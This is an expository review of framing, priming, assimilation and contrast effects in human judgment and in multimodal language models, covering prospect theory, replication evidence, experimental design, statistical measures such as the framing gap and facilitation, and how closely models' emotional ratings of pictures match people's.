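# Framing, priming and contrast effects on judgments by multimodal language models

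## What framing, priming and contrast effects are

People's judgments depend partly on things that have no bearing on what they are judging, such as the wording of a question, what they saw just before, and the items they have for comparison. Psychologists call these influences framing, priming, assimilation and contrast. More recently, researchers have tested for them in language models, which learn from large collections of text to predict what comes next, and in vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. They take the designs of these tests, and often the exact wording, from experiments on people. A model's result means little without a human baseline, which is how people respond in the same test.

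A framing effect is a change in judgment or choice caused by describing the same facts in different words. A shopper who likes ground beef labeled "80% lean" may hesitate over the same beef labeled "20% fat".

Priming is the influence of one stimulus, the prime, on the response to another, the target. Someone who fills the gap in SO_P after a conversation about dinner will probably write SOUP, while someone who has just talked about laundry is more likely to write SOAP.

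A contrast effect is a shift of a judgment away from its context. For example, a plain apartment looks better to someone who has just toured three dingy ones. Assimilation is the opposite shift, toward the context, as when the same apartment looks better because it is on a pretty street.

Framing changes only the description of the thing being judged, while priming keeps that description the same and adds other material. Contrast and assimilation are the directions in which a judgment can move, away from the prime or toward it. Because a prime can produce either one, a report of "a priming effect" on ratings is incomplete without the direction.

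### The disease problem and prospect theory

In the most famous framing experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease "expected to kill 600 people", and to choose between two programs against it. One group of 152 students read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, while another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

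| Wording | Sure program | Gamble | Chose the sure program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | "200 people will be saved" | "1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved"; "2/3 probability that no people will be saved" | 72% |
| Losses | "400 people will die" | "1/3 probability that nobody will die"; "2/3 probability that 600 people will die" | 22% |

The two sure programs are the same, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. The two gambles are also the same, and all four options leave 200 survivors on average. Yet support for the sure program was 50 percentage points lower under loss wording. This difference is the framing gap, defined as the share choosing the safe option under gain wording minus the share choosing it under loss wording.

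Preferring the sure program is no mistake in itself, since a person may simply dislike gambling with lives. The trouble lies in the switch. Decision theorists hold that a preference should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions the chooser happens to read, a principle they call description invariance, and the two groups together violate it. (Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The gap is a fact about groups.)

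Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, which they had published two years earlier. On this theory people evaluate gains and losses from a reference point, where classical theory has them evaluate final outcomes, and the wording helps to set that point. "Saved" suggests a starting point at which all 600 are dead, so every survivor is a gain. "Die" suggests a starting point at which all 600 are alive, so every death is a loss. A value function *v* then converts gains and losses into subjective value, and a weighting function *w* converts probabilities into decision weights. An option that yields *x* with probability *p* and *y* with probability *q* is worth

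*V* = *w*(*p*) · *v*(*x*) + *w*(*q*) · *v*(*y*).

The value function flattens as gains or losses grow. The step from gaining $10 to gaining $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120, and the same is true of losses. Saving 600 people therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the gamble seems better, because 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths therefore seems less bad than 400 for certain.

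*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) sets out a later version of the theory, which uses *v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains and *v*(*x*) = −2.25 · (−*x*)^0.88 for losses. These constants come from choices about money, so applying them to lives is only an illustration. If each value is multiplied by its stated probability, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the sure program has the higher value. When the same options are described as losses, 400 certain deaths come to about −439 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths comes to about −418, so the gamble has the higher value.

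The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. In this calculation it multiplies both options under the loss wording, so it cannot change which one comes out ahead. The curvature determines that, although people often explain the disease problem by loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman add a second influence, the weighting function. People give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, so a two-in-three chance of disaster counts for less than two thirds.

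One weakness of this explanation is that "200 people will be saved" doesn't specify what happens to the other 400. Some respondents may take it to mean *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" to mean *at least* 400, in which case the sure program would be better than the gamble under the first wording and worse under the second. Fuzzy-trace theory, a rival account, holds that people reduce the options to a rough gist, so they prefer "some saved" to "some saved or none saved", but prefer "some die or none die" to "some die". Another account explains the choices only by whether each description contains good news, bad news or both.

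DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested these ideas with 1,697 US adults and four scenarios: a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual partial description of the sure option, people took the gamble 23.8% of the time under gain wording and 47.5% under loss wording, a gap of 23.7 points. When the descriptions of both options included the good and the bad part, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%, a gap of about 10 points. Completing the descriptions thus removed more than half of the usual effect, a drop that prospect theory does not predict because it has no rule for missing information. Earlier studies, most of them small, had typically found no effect with complete descriptions, and the rival accounts did not easily explain the 10 points that remained. The one version that did explain them assumes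 that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved".

### Three kinds of framing

By the late 1990s, framing research looked contradictory because positive wording helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* that researchers had been using the word "framing" for different manipulations that work through different mechanisms.

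Risky-choice framing presents a choice between a sure option and a gamble in terms of either gains or losses, as in the disease problem. The wording affects how willing people are to take a risk.

Attribute framing describes one property of a thing positively or negatively, as with the lean and fatty beef, which affects how people evaluate the thing. Attribute framing need not involve a gamble, so prospect theory does not explain it. Most researchers favor the simpler explanation that a positive label calls up positive associations and a negative label calls up negative ones, which makes the label a sort of prime. In a well-known medical example of positive and negative wording, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that surgery was considerably more attractive to people, relative to radiation therapy, when they read the chances of living instead of the chances of dying.

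Goal framing concerns persuasion. For example, a leaflet can stress what a patient gains by having a screening test or what the patient loses by skipping it.

The evidence for the three kinds of framing is very uneven. Kühberger puts the risky-choice effect at a Cohen's *d* of about 0.6, meaning that responses to the two wordings differ by about 0.6 standard deviations. Results for attribute framing are mostly in the expected direction, but Kühberger knew of only one relevant meta-analysis, on food, in which wording changed attitudes strongly (*d* = 0.82) and intentions hardly at all (0.05). Meta-analyses of goal framing find effects of around 0.10 or smaller, many indistinguishable from zero.

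The boundary between attribute and risky-choice framing may also be less firm than the typology suggests. Kühberger describes an experiment in which people evaluated the sure option and the gamble separately. The wording changed their view of the sure option but had little effect on their view of the gamble. If this holds generally, the effect in the disease problem is largely attribute framing of the sure option.

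Political scientists and communication researchers also use "framing" more loosely. For example, a newspaper can present aid to the poor as a humanitarian duty or as a cost to taxpayers. These frames raise different considerations, so a reader who responds to them differently has not violated description invariance. This report excludes such frames because its definition requires both wordings to state the same facts.

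### Priming, and what has replicated

In semantic priming, reading a word makes words with related meanings easier to recognize. For example, people recognize *doctor* faster after reading *nurse* than after reading *cat*. The usual explanation, summarized in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024), is spreading activation. Related concepts have strong links in memory, so reading one word partly activates related words, which then need less input to reach the threshold for recognition.

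Affective priming works through valence, which is how positive or negative something seems. *Lateralized Affective Word Priming and Gender Effect* describes the experiment that introduced the method. A prime word appeared for 200 milliseconds, a target word followed 100 milliseconds later, and participants indicated whether the target was good or bad. They answered faster when the two words had the same valence than when they differed, as when *gift* came before *crime*. Researchers have also tried priming with arousal, which is how calming or stirring something is.

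Affective priming also seems to depend on the task, though the evidence is mixed. *Valence makes a stronger contribution than arousal to affective priming* cites a meta-analysis of 25 years of research, which found the effect when people evaluated the target or read it aloud, but not when they only decided whether it was a real word. The paper's own experiments did find the effect in that last task, for valence and arousal separately.

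Social priming is the much bolder claim that an incidental cue can change attitudes or behavior with no obvious connection to it. In one well-known study, people who had encountered the word *professor* scored 13 percent better on a trivia test than those who had encountered *soccer hooligans*. In another, words about old age made people walk more slowly.

Semantic priming is well supported. In *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages*, Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 25,163 participants across 19 languages and found the expected difference in response times between related and unrelated word pairs, with some variation between languages.

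Most attempts to replicate social priming have failed. Mac Giolla and colleagues collected 70 close replications of 49 published findings. Twelve of the 18 attempts that involved an original author succeeded, with an average effect of *d* = 0.40 across the 18. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002. Defenders argue that these effects are delicate and that replicators may miss some unknown condition, but that condition would have had to spoil all 52 independent attempts. A large conventional meta-analysis from 2023 did conclude that social priming is real, but a conventional meta-analysis inherits any biases in the published studies. Until independent teams get positive results, there is little reason to count these findings as facts about people.

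*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) allows a direct comparison between framing and social priming. It reports retests of 13 published effects in 36 samples, with 6,344 people in all. The framing effect in the disease problem replicated, with an overall *d* of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original study, and was significant in 86% of the samples.

Two social primes in the same battery, both of them pictures, failed to replicate. In one test, participants estimated the time of day in four photographs and then answered political questions. For half of them, two of the photographs contained an American flag. In the other test, participants answered demographic questions on a page with a faint image of $100 bills in the background, then completed a questionnaire about the fairness of society. The original studies had reported effects of 0.50 and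 0.80, but the replications found effects of 0.03 and −0.02. *Do subtle reminders of money change people's political views?* (2015) describes high-powered replications of four money-priming effects, including the one with the banknotes. The average effect across those replications was 0.03.

If a model's political answers shifted after it saw a picture of a flag, that would not be evidence that the model is "humanlike", because people's answers do not reliably shift in this way.

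Even for the disease problem, the well-known 1981 percentages are a poor standard for comparison. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of this type in which 63% of choices went to the sure gain and 41% to the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. A later study that systematically varied the topic, numbers and layout found a gap of about 26 points, and DeKay found 23.7. A model with a gap of 50 points would therefore match the 1981 students but show about twice the usual human effect. The majority choice also does not always reverse. DeKay's respondents slightly favored the sure option even under loss wording.

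### Toward the context or away from it

The inclusion/exclusion model, a classic theory by the social psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless, explains when context pulls a judgment closer (assimilation) and when it pushes it away (contrast). They proposed that people judge something by forming a mental picture of it and another of a standard to compare it with, both on the spot and from whatever comes to mind. Context produces assimilation when people include it in their picture of the thing. If they leave it out, it can become part of the standard and produce contrast.

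Their best-known demonstration used political scandal to show that the same prime can move judgments in opposite directions, depending on the question that follows. Participants who had just thought about a disgraced politician rated politicians in general as less trustworthy. This is assimilation, since the disgraced politician belongs to the group. But they rated particular other politicians as *more* trustworthy, because the disgraced politician was not part of what they were judging and instead served as a standard of comparison.

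The sorting also depends on factors such as whether the context seems relevant and whether people notice its influence. Someone who suspects that an unrelated picture has affected their opinion may try to discount it, and may overcorrect.

Assimilation and contrast can both occur within one experiment. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed people sentences in which the strength of each word's color marked how important the word supposedly was to a fact-checking program, and asked them to rate one word's importance from 1 to 7. When the colors were random, ratings moved toward the color of the word on the left if the two formed a phrase, as *New* and *York* do, and away from the color of neighbors that were not part of a phrase with the rated word. This fits inclusion and exclusion, but Jacovi and colleagues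 suggest instead that phrases encourage people to look at the whole and unrelated neighbors encourage them to look at details. The pattern was less consistent when the colors came from a real program's scores. Neighbors on the right within a phrase then produced assimilation in some cases and contrast in others, so the direction of a context effect is hard to predict even with a theory.

### How a picture becomes context for a model

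A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does all further computation on those vectors. A vision-language model also converts pictures into vectors of the same kind.

In a common design, a component called a vision encoder divides the picture into a grid of small squares and computes a vector for each square, using information from the rest of the picture as well. A second, smaller network converts these into vectors of the size that the language model uses for words. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide. That makes a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 image tokens, which go into the same sequence as the tokens of the user's question. (Some other designs keep the picture's vectors out of the sequence and feed them in through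 extra layers.)

From then on the model processes both kinds of token in the same way. In each layer, an operation called attention updates a token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, in most models only the earlier ones. The position that produces the answer can therefore draw on any part of the picture, any earlier rating and any sentence in the prompt. So for a model, a prime is anything in its context other than the target. If an experimenter puts a photograph of a snake above a question about tax policy, nothing in the architecture marks the photograph as irrelevant, so a model that ignores it has learned to do so in training.

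This is a looser notion of a prime than the one used in experiments on people, and the clearest difference is timing. Experiments on people control the interval between prime and target in milliseconds. *Is Accessing of Words Affected by Affective Valence Only?*, for instance, compared intervals of 50, 150, 200 and 400 milliseconds. A model's prime stays available for as long as its tokens remain in the context. An experimenter can change the order of prime and target or put more text between them, but that varies their distance in the text, not in time. Response time, the main measure in human priming, also has no good counterpart, because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether the word before it was *nurse* or *cat*. Researchers usually compare the probabilities of the model's answers instead.

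A participant in the flag experiment could judge the time of day from the shadows without ever looking at the flag, whereas a vision-language model processes every square of the picture. The "attention" in the model's layers is a set of numerical weights, and a large weight on a square is not evidence that the model noticed it the way a person notices a flag.

Awareness is the hardest of the three to carry over to language models. Researchers can show people a prime too briefly for them to report it, or ask them afterwards whether they saw a connection. The answer matters in the inclusion/exclusion model because people who notice an irrelevant influence may correct for it. A language model generates its answer to the same question with the picture still in its context, and nobody has shown that such an answer measures awareness. A picture in a prompt is more like one that an experimenter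 shows openly before asking a question than like a prime shown too briefly to report. People tend to assume that a picture shown openly is relevant to the question, and a model that learned from human conversation may well respond as if it were.

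## How the effects are measured and compared with people

Anything in a model's context can act as a prime, so researchers have to keep the context the same except for the one thing they are testing. They usually give a model the same items under two conditions, such as gain and loss wording, or a happy face and a meaningless picture, and compare the answers.

### Setting up the test

Each scenario, word or picture that the model judges should appear in both conditions. If an experiment describes outcomes as gains in all the disease scenarios and as losses in all the storm scenarios, a difference in the answers could come from the wording or from the topic.

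The two versions of an item should also differ only in the wording or the prime. This is hard to achieve because models infer details that a prompt leaves out. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment in which the prompt gave a product's price as $8 instead of $5. The model's answers reflected an assumption that the whole market had shifted, including competitors' prices. Similarly, a loss wording could lead a model to infer that a situation is worse in ways the text doesn't mention.

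Answer order can also mask a framing effect. If the safe option is always A and the model tends to answer A, the share of safe choices rises under both wordings. This doesn't create a framing gap by itself, but it can push both shares toward 100% and hide a gap that would otherwise appear. Researchers therefore swap the options' positions in half of the runs or randomize them. Labels can matter as much as positions. Lin cites work in which changing "Case 1" to "(A)" altered models' moral judgments.

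Each run should start a new conversation, unless the study is about the effect of earlier answers. Chat websites may carry over memory or custom instructions, so Lin recommends using programming interfaces, which also let researchers fix the model version. Some research software stores replies and returns the stored copy when the same prompt is sent again, so one answer would be counted several times.

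Researchers can give a model both versions of the disease problem in separate conversations and compare its answers item by item, because nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. This is rarely possible with people, who will remember the first version when they read the second.

Researchers need to run each version of a prompt more than once because a model's answers vary. The model computes a probability for every possible next token and normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. Researchers can repeat the prompt a fixed number of times or until the estimate is precise enough. Lin gives the example of continuing until the 95% confidence interval for a mean rating on a five-point scale extends no more than 0.2 points on either side of the mean.

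Setting the temperature to zero makes a model almost always give its most likely answer, which can badly distort a framing gap. Suppose a model picks the safe option with a probability of 90% under gain wording and 55% under loss wording. At temperature zero, it would almost always pick the safe option under both, and the gap would shrink from 35 points to about 0. If the probabilities were 55% and 45%, the gap would grow from 10 points to about 100. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

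Finally, researchers should settle the analysis before they collect the data. Each run costs so little that a researcher can try dozens of wordings and settings and report only those that produced an effect. Lin recommends registering the prompts, settings, stopping rule and main comparison in advance, and disclosing any abandoned prompt versions.

### The framing gap and its uncertainty

If *s* is the number of safe choices and *n* the number of valid answers under each wording, then

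framing gap = 100 × (*s*gain / *n*gain − *s*loss / *n*loss).

In an invented example, a model chooses the safe option in 90% of runs under gain wording (108 of 120) and 55% under loss wording (66 of 120), a gap of 35 percentage points.

Another 240 runs would give a slightly different gap. Newcombe's method expresses this uncertainty by computing an interval for each share and then combining the two. The 95% intervals here are about 83.3% to 94.2% for the 90% share under gain wording, and 46.1% to 63.6% for the 55% share under loss wording. The gap would be smaller if the gain share were lower and the loss share higher. The gain share is 6.7 points above its lower limit and the loss share is 8.6 points below its upper limit, so the lower limit for the gap is 35 − √(6.7² + 8.6²), or about 24 points. The distances to the opposite limits are 4.2 and 8.9 points, so the upper limit for the gap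 is 35 + √(4.2² + 8.9²), or about 45 points.

Whether a gap matters in practice is a separate question from whether it differs from zero. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, set a threshold of 10 points before most of their runs, in a study that let models read extra information cards. They call a model "swayed" if its gap is at least 10 points in either direction and the interval excludes zero, and "within threshold" if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10. Anything else is "inconclusive". Here is how the rule sorts three invented results:

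| Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 of 120 | 66 of 120 | 35 | 24 to 45 | Swayed |
| 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 10 | −9 to 29 | Inconclusive |
| 114 of 120 | 111 of 120 | 2.5 | −4 to 9 | Within threshold |

The last two results are both "not significant" because their intervals include zero, but only the 120-run experiment rules out a gap of 10 points or more, at least for the prompts it used. The 30-run experiment is compatible with no effect and also with a gap of 24 points, about the size of the usual human effect, so reporting it as "no framing effect" would be a mistake.

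A statistically significant effect can also be too small to matter. With 12,000 runs per wording, a gap of 2 points would be clearly distinguishable from zero but unimportant for most purposes.

The 10-point threshold is a judgment call, and "swayed" is a weaker label than it may seem. It would apply to a measured gap of 12 points with an interval from 1 to 23, even though the true gap could easily be below 10. In the first row of the table, the whole interval lies above 10, which supports the stronger claim that the true gap is more than 10 points.

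### Facilitation

When researchers can read a model's probabilities directly, they can detect shifts too small to change its answer. Facilitation does this by comparing the log-probability of one target answer after two different primes:

*F* = ln *P*(target | context, prime 1) − ln *P*(target | context, prime 2).

A positive value means that the first prime made the target more likely than the second did. *Visual Priming Effect on Large-scale Vision Language Models* (Yoshida, Sakajo and colleagues, 2025) used the measure with emojis and other pictures as primes and an image of random pixels as the comparison. For answers of several tokens, it averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens.

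Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model classifies a film review and gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 with a happy face in the prompt and 0.6 with the noise image. Facilitation is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = −0.22 + 0.51, or about 0.29. Since *e*^0.29 is about 1.33, the answer is about a third more likely with the happy face than with the noise image. "Positive" is the most likely answer in both cases, so a test that recorded only the top answer would miss the difference.

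Facilitation measures a ratio, so a rise from 0.06 to 0.08 gives the same value (0.29) as a rise from 0.6 to 0.8, even though the first is a change of only 2 percentage points. A rare word can therefore show high facilitation without ever becoming the model's answer.

The measure also doesn't account for the competing answers. Suppose a picture lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.6 to 0.5 and of "negative" from 0.4 to 0.1, with the rest going to other words. Facilitation for "positive" is −0.18, even though "positive" is now five times as likely as "negative", up from 1.5 times. Yoshida and colleagues report three cases in which a helpful picture raised accuracy compared with noise while average facilitation was negative, so checking both accuracy and facilitation is useful.

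### Ratings, errors and effect sizes

The simplest measure for ratings is the rating with the prime minus the rating without it, averaged over all items. If a neutral photograph scores 5.0 for pleasantness by itself and 4.6 after a series of sad ones, the shift is −0.4, which is assimilation. A score of 5.4 would be a contrast effect of the same size.

Two other measures compare a model's ratings, *m*, with average human ratings of the same items, *h*:

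signed error = average of (*m* − *h*)

root-mean-square error (RMSE) = √(average of (*m* − *h*)²).

Signed error shows the direction of a bias, RMSE shows the typical size of a miss, and a rank correlation shows how closely a model's ordering matches people's. For example, suppose people rate four words 2, 3, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale. A model that rates them 3, 4, 6 and 7 has a signed error of +1 and an RMSE of 1, although it ranks the words exactly as people do. A model that rates them 3, 2, 6 and 5 also has an RMSE of 1, but its signed error is 0 because its errors cancel out, and it reverses the order of the first two words and of the last two.

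The three measures can move in different directions. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, asked models to rate words for concreteness and for how easily they call up a mental image, with and without a picture in the prompt. In some cases a photograph improved the ranking of the words but increased both kinds of error. RMSE can also fall even when a model has used the picture badly. For example, if a model rates everything too low, a picture that raises all its ratings will bring them closer to people's.

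An RMSE means little without something to compare it with. A program that gave every word the same rating, the average of all the human ratings, would have an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of those ratings, which was 1.16 for concreteness in Jiang and colleagues' study. LLaVA-1.5 did worse, with an RMSE of 1.38, even without a picture to prime it.

In the same study, even "neutral" pictures raised the error of the model InternVL3. Its RMSE on concreteness was 0.88 with no picture, 1.00 with a plain white one and 1.70 with random noise. An effect measured against a noise image may therefore be partly due to the noise.

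Cohen's *d* puts shifts from different scales into a common unit. For paired measurements,

*d* = mean shift / standard deviation of the shifts.

The effect size *d* is the shift in ratings divided by their standard deviation. Models often give much less varied answers than people do, so a model can have a larger *d* even when its ratings shift less. If a model's ratings move by 0.05 points with a standard deviation of 0.025, *d* is 2, which would be enormous in a psychology experiment. If people's ratings move by 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 1, *d* is only 0.5, even though the shift is ten times as large.

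Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether a series of earlier verdicts changes a model's next yes-or-no judgment, and found a *d* of −0.17, or about 5 percentage points. Temkit averaged ten runs before computing the standard deviation, which removes some of the random variation, so the same shift produces a larger *d* than it would with single answers. A *d* computed this way isn't directly comparable with the *d* of 0.6 for people in the disease problem. Percentage points or rating points are safer for such comparisons.

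### Three kinds of human baseline

The easiest human baseline to obtain is a published result. If the result has replicated, comparing a model with it can show whether the model's effect has the same direction and roughly the same size as people's. But the participants may have answered decades ago, in a different setting and with different instructions. A model that matches people on published items also may not match them on new ones. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded items in ways that greatly changed their meaning, and the models' answers then diverged notably from people's. This happened even with CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on data from psychology experiments.

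Psychologists have collected average ratings for thousands of words and pictures, and researchers can compare a model's ratings with these item by item. The comparison shows how close the model comes to the average person under the conditions in which people gave the ratings, but not how people would respond to a prime. If a photograph moves a model's rating of a word away from the published average, the same photograph might have moved people's ratings too.

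Only a matched new experiment settles that, by giving people the same items under the same two conditions. Jiang and colleagues ran one with 50 participants and 500 words. Each person rated 100 words for how easily they evoke a mental image, half of them beside a white square and half beside a retrieved photograph, and never saw the same word twice. This gave five ratings for each combination of word and picture. The comparison of interest is then

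excess shift = model's shift − people's shift.

When the photograph clearly matched the word, LLaVA-1.5 rated the word 0.52 points higher than it did with the white square, and people rated it 0.51 points higher. When the photograph had nothing to do with the word, LLaVA-1.5's ratings still rose by 0.43 points, while people's rose by only 0.05. The model's problem is therefore its response to irrelevant pictures, since matching ones shift its ratings about as much as they shift people's. Researchers should test the difference between the model and people directly, because a significant shift in one and a nonsignificant shift in the other doesn't establish that the two differ.

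A new experiment with people may still not provide a matched comparison. The students in Chandramouli and Gernand's study saw the gain scenarios first and saw each topic in only one wording, so the effect of framing on their answers can't be separated from the effects of topic or fatigue.

Even with good matching, people and models may use a rating scale differently. Lin argues that before comparing average scores, researchers must show that a given rating reflects the same level of the underlying quality in both. Comparing how much ratings shift requires less evidence, because any constant difference between people and models cancels out. However, a model that uses only the top and bottom of the scale will still seem to shift more.

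*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for vision-language models and found a human baseline in 49, only one of which stated a time limit for the human participants. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for a different kind of AI test, reports should give the number of participants, how researchers recruited them and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. The same details would help in studies of vision-language models.

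### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand people

A model that answers 1,000 times, each in a fresh conversation, provides 1,000 random draws from one set of probabilities. Lin (2025) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs* that these draws may be independent of one another, but not in the way that different people are. The draws all come from the same trained network, while people differ in upbringing, mood, knowledge and taste. Treating the draws as 1,000 participants therefore makes evidence about models in general look far more certain than it is. When a study covers fewer than about five models, Lin advises treating differences between them as a description of those models only.

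Repetition has a similar limit with items. If a researcher runs *n* items *K* times each, Miller shows that the variance of the average score is

(*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*,

where *B* is the variance between items and *W* the average variance between runs of the same item. More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, with yes-or-no scores and items spread evenly from very hard to very easy, two runs per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Beyond that point only new items help.

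A single scenario isn't enough to estimate *B*. A thousand runs of the disease problem measure a model's response to that problem very precisely, but not its response to framing in general. Similarly, if the worked example's 120 runs per wording came from four scenarios with 30 runs each, the interval of 24 to 45 points describes those four scenarios and could be much too narrow for a fifth.

Statisticians deal with this by treating all the answers to one item, or to a group of related items, as a cluster. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one. Temkit's analysis has 8,387 observations but only 63 items, or about 133 observations per item. The standard correction is

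effective sample size = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *N* is the number of observations, *m* the number per item and *r* the correlation between observations of the same item. With *r* at 0.066, which sounds negligible, the 8,387 observations are worth about 870 independent ones.

Comparing the two conditions within each item recovers some precision, because items rated highly in one condition are usually rated highly in the other, and subtracting one rating from the other removes this shared variation. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now automates paired and clustered comparisons, so there is little reason to omit them.

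### Refusals and unreadable answers

Models sometimes refuse, hedge or answer in a form that a program can't read. If this happens more often in one condition, dropping those answers biases the result. The invented model from earlier made 66 safe choices and 54 gambles under loss wording. If it had refused to gamble with lives in 20 of those 54 runs and given no answer, its safe share would have risen from 55% (66 of 120) to 66% (66 of 100). The gap would have fallen from 35 points to 24, even though the number of safe choices stayed the same.

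In Temkit's data, 7.09% of answers were unreadable, ranging from 6.29% to 9.71% across conditions. Temkit recalculated the effect under two extreme assumptions about what those answers would have been. The original *d* of −0.17 became −0.025 under one and −0.32 under the other. Both extremes are unlikely, but a small share of unreadable answers can clearly change the estimate of a small effect.

The program that reads the answers can bias the results. Temkit's first version recognized "no" more readily than "yes", which made the measured effect too small. Jiang and colleagues' program kept the first number in a reply if it fell within the scale, so a reply that began by repeating "on a scale from 1 to 5" would have counted as a 1. Although they told the models to answer with only a number, 6.19% of the concreteness replies contained no valid number. Averaging over five versions of each prompt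 left only 0.2% of the ratings missing, but some averages use fewer than five answers. Saving the raw replies lets other researchers check how the program read them. Reporting the rate of unreadable answers for each condition shows whether those answers could account for the effect.

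## How closely models' ratings of words and pictures match people's

In the simplest comparison between models and people, researchers ask a model to rate words or pictures one at a time, with no framing, priming or other manipulation, and check how well its ratings agree with published human averages. The result describes the model's baseline judgments.

### The picture sets and the main results

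Psychologists assembled most of these pictures to evoke emotions in experiments. The International Affective Picture System (IAPS) is one of the oldest sets, with about 1,200 photographs. The Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS) has 1,356 photographs of people, faces, animals, objects and landscapes, rated by 204 mostly European participants. The Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS) has 900 pictures, rated by 822 people who each judged only valence or only arousal. The Geneva Affective Picture Database (GAPED) has 730 pictures, about 70% of which show snakes, spiders, mistreated animals or violations of human rights. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Library of AI-Generated Affective Images (LAI-GAI)* is the newest, with 847 generated pictures rated by more than 2,400 people from 58 countries.

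Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, gave five models the same rating tasks that people had done, and ran each model 20 times to simulate 20 participants. On ANEW, a standard list of emotional English words, GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. (A correlation of 1 means the two sets of averages fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) For the OASIS pictures, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.81.

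In *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes*, Romeo and Testolin (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate every picture in NAPS ten times. GPT-4o's ratings were closest to people's. Claude's were also close, but it refused about 6% of the time.

In Alrasheed, Alghihab and colleagues' *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo rated the GAPED pictures from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 for valence and 0.72 for arousal. When it worked only from its own written descriptions of the pictures, the correlations were still 0.79 and 0.65. The agreement therefore seems to depend more on what a picture shows, which words can convey, than on how it looks.

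Two later studies cover more models. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) collected 50 ratings per picture and scale from each of seven models. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how models respond as a young or old person, but they also had 17 models rate OASIS with no age in the prompt, and only those ratings are relevant here.

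| Study | Pictures | Models | Scale | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogg and colleagues | OASIS, 900 | GPT-4o | 1–7 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Romeo and Testolin | NAPS, 1,356 | GPT-4o | 1–9 | 0.91 (ranks) | 0.77 (ranks) |
| Alrasheed and colleagues | GAPED, 730 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0–100 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Nowicki and colleagues | IAPS, 692 | Average of 7 | 1–9 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Nowicki and colleagues | NAPS, 504 | Average of 7 | 1–7 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
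| Nowicki and colleagues | LAI-GAI, 480 | Average of 7 | 1–7 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Ridoy and colleagues | OASIS, 900 | Median of 17 | 1–7 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

(LAI-GAI has separate scales for positive and negative feeling, and the correlation was 0.96 on both.)

The abstract of *Visual Affect Analysis* gives correlations above 0.75. Correlations averaged 0.82 for LAI-GAI, 0.76 for NAPS and 0.71 for IAPS across all seven models and all scales, including those for single emotions such as fear. Safety filters kept Gemini 2.5 Flash from rating 88 of the 1,676 pictures, so the ones it did rate were probably slightly milder than the full set.

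### Why arousal agrees less well

People agree less about arousal than about valence, which limits how well any model can match their average arousal ratings. On LAI-GAI, the average arousal ratings of two halves of the human raters correlate at 0.69, compared with 0.98 or more for the valence scales. But disagreement among people doesn't fully explain the models' weaker match on arousal, because the models' correlations with people's average ratings had a mean of just 0.44. On IAPS, the corresponding figures were 0.85 for people and 0.52 for the models.

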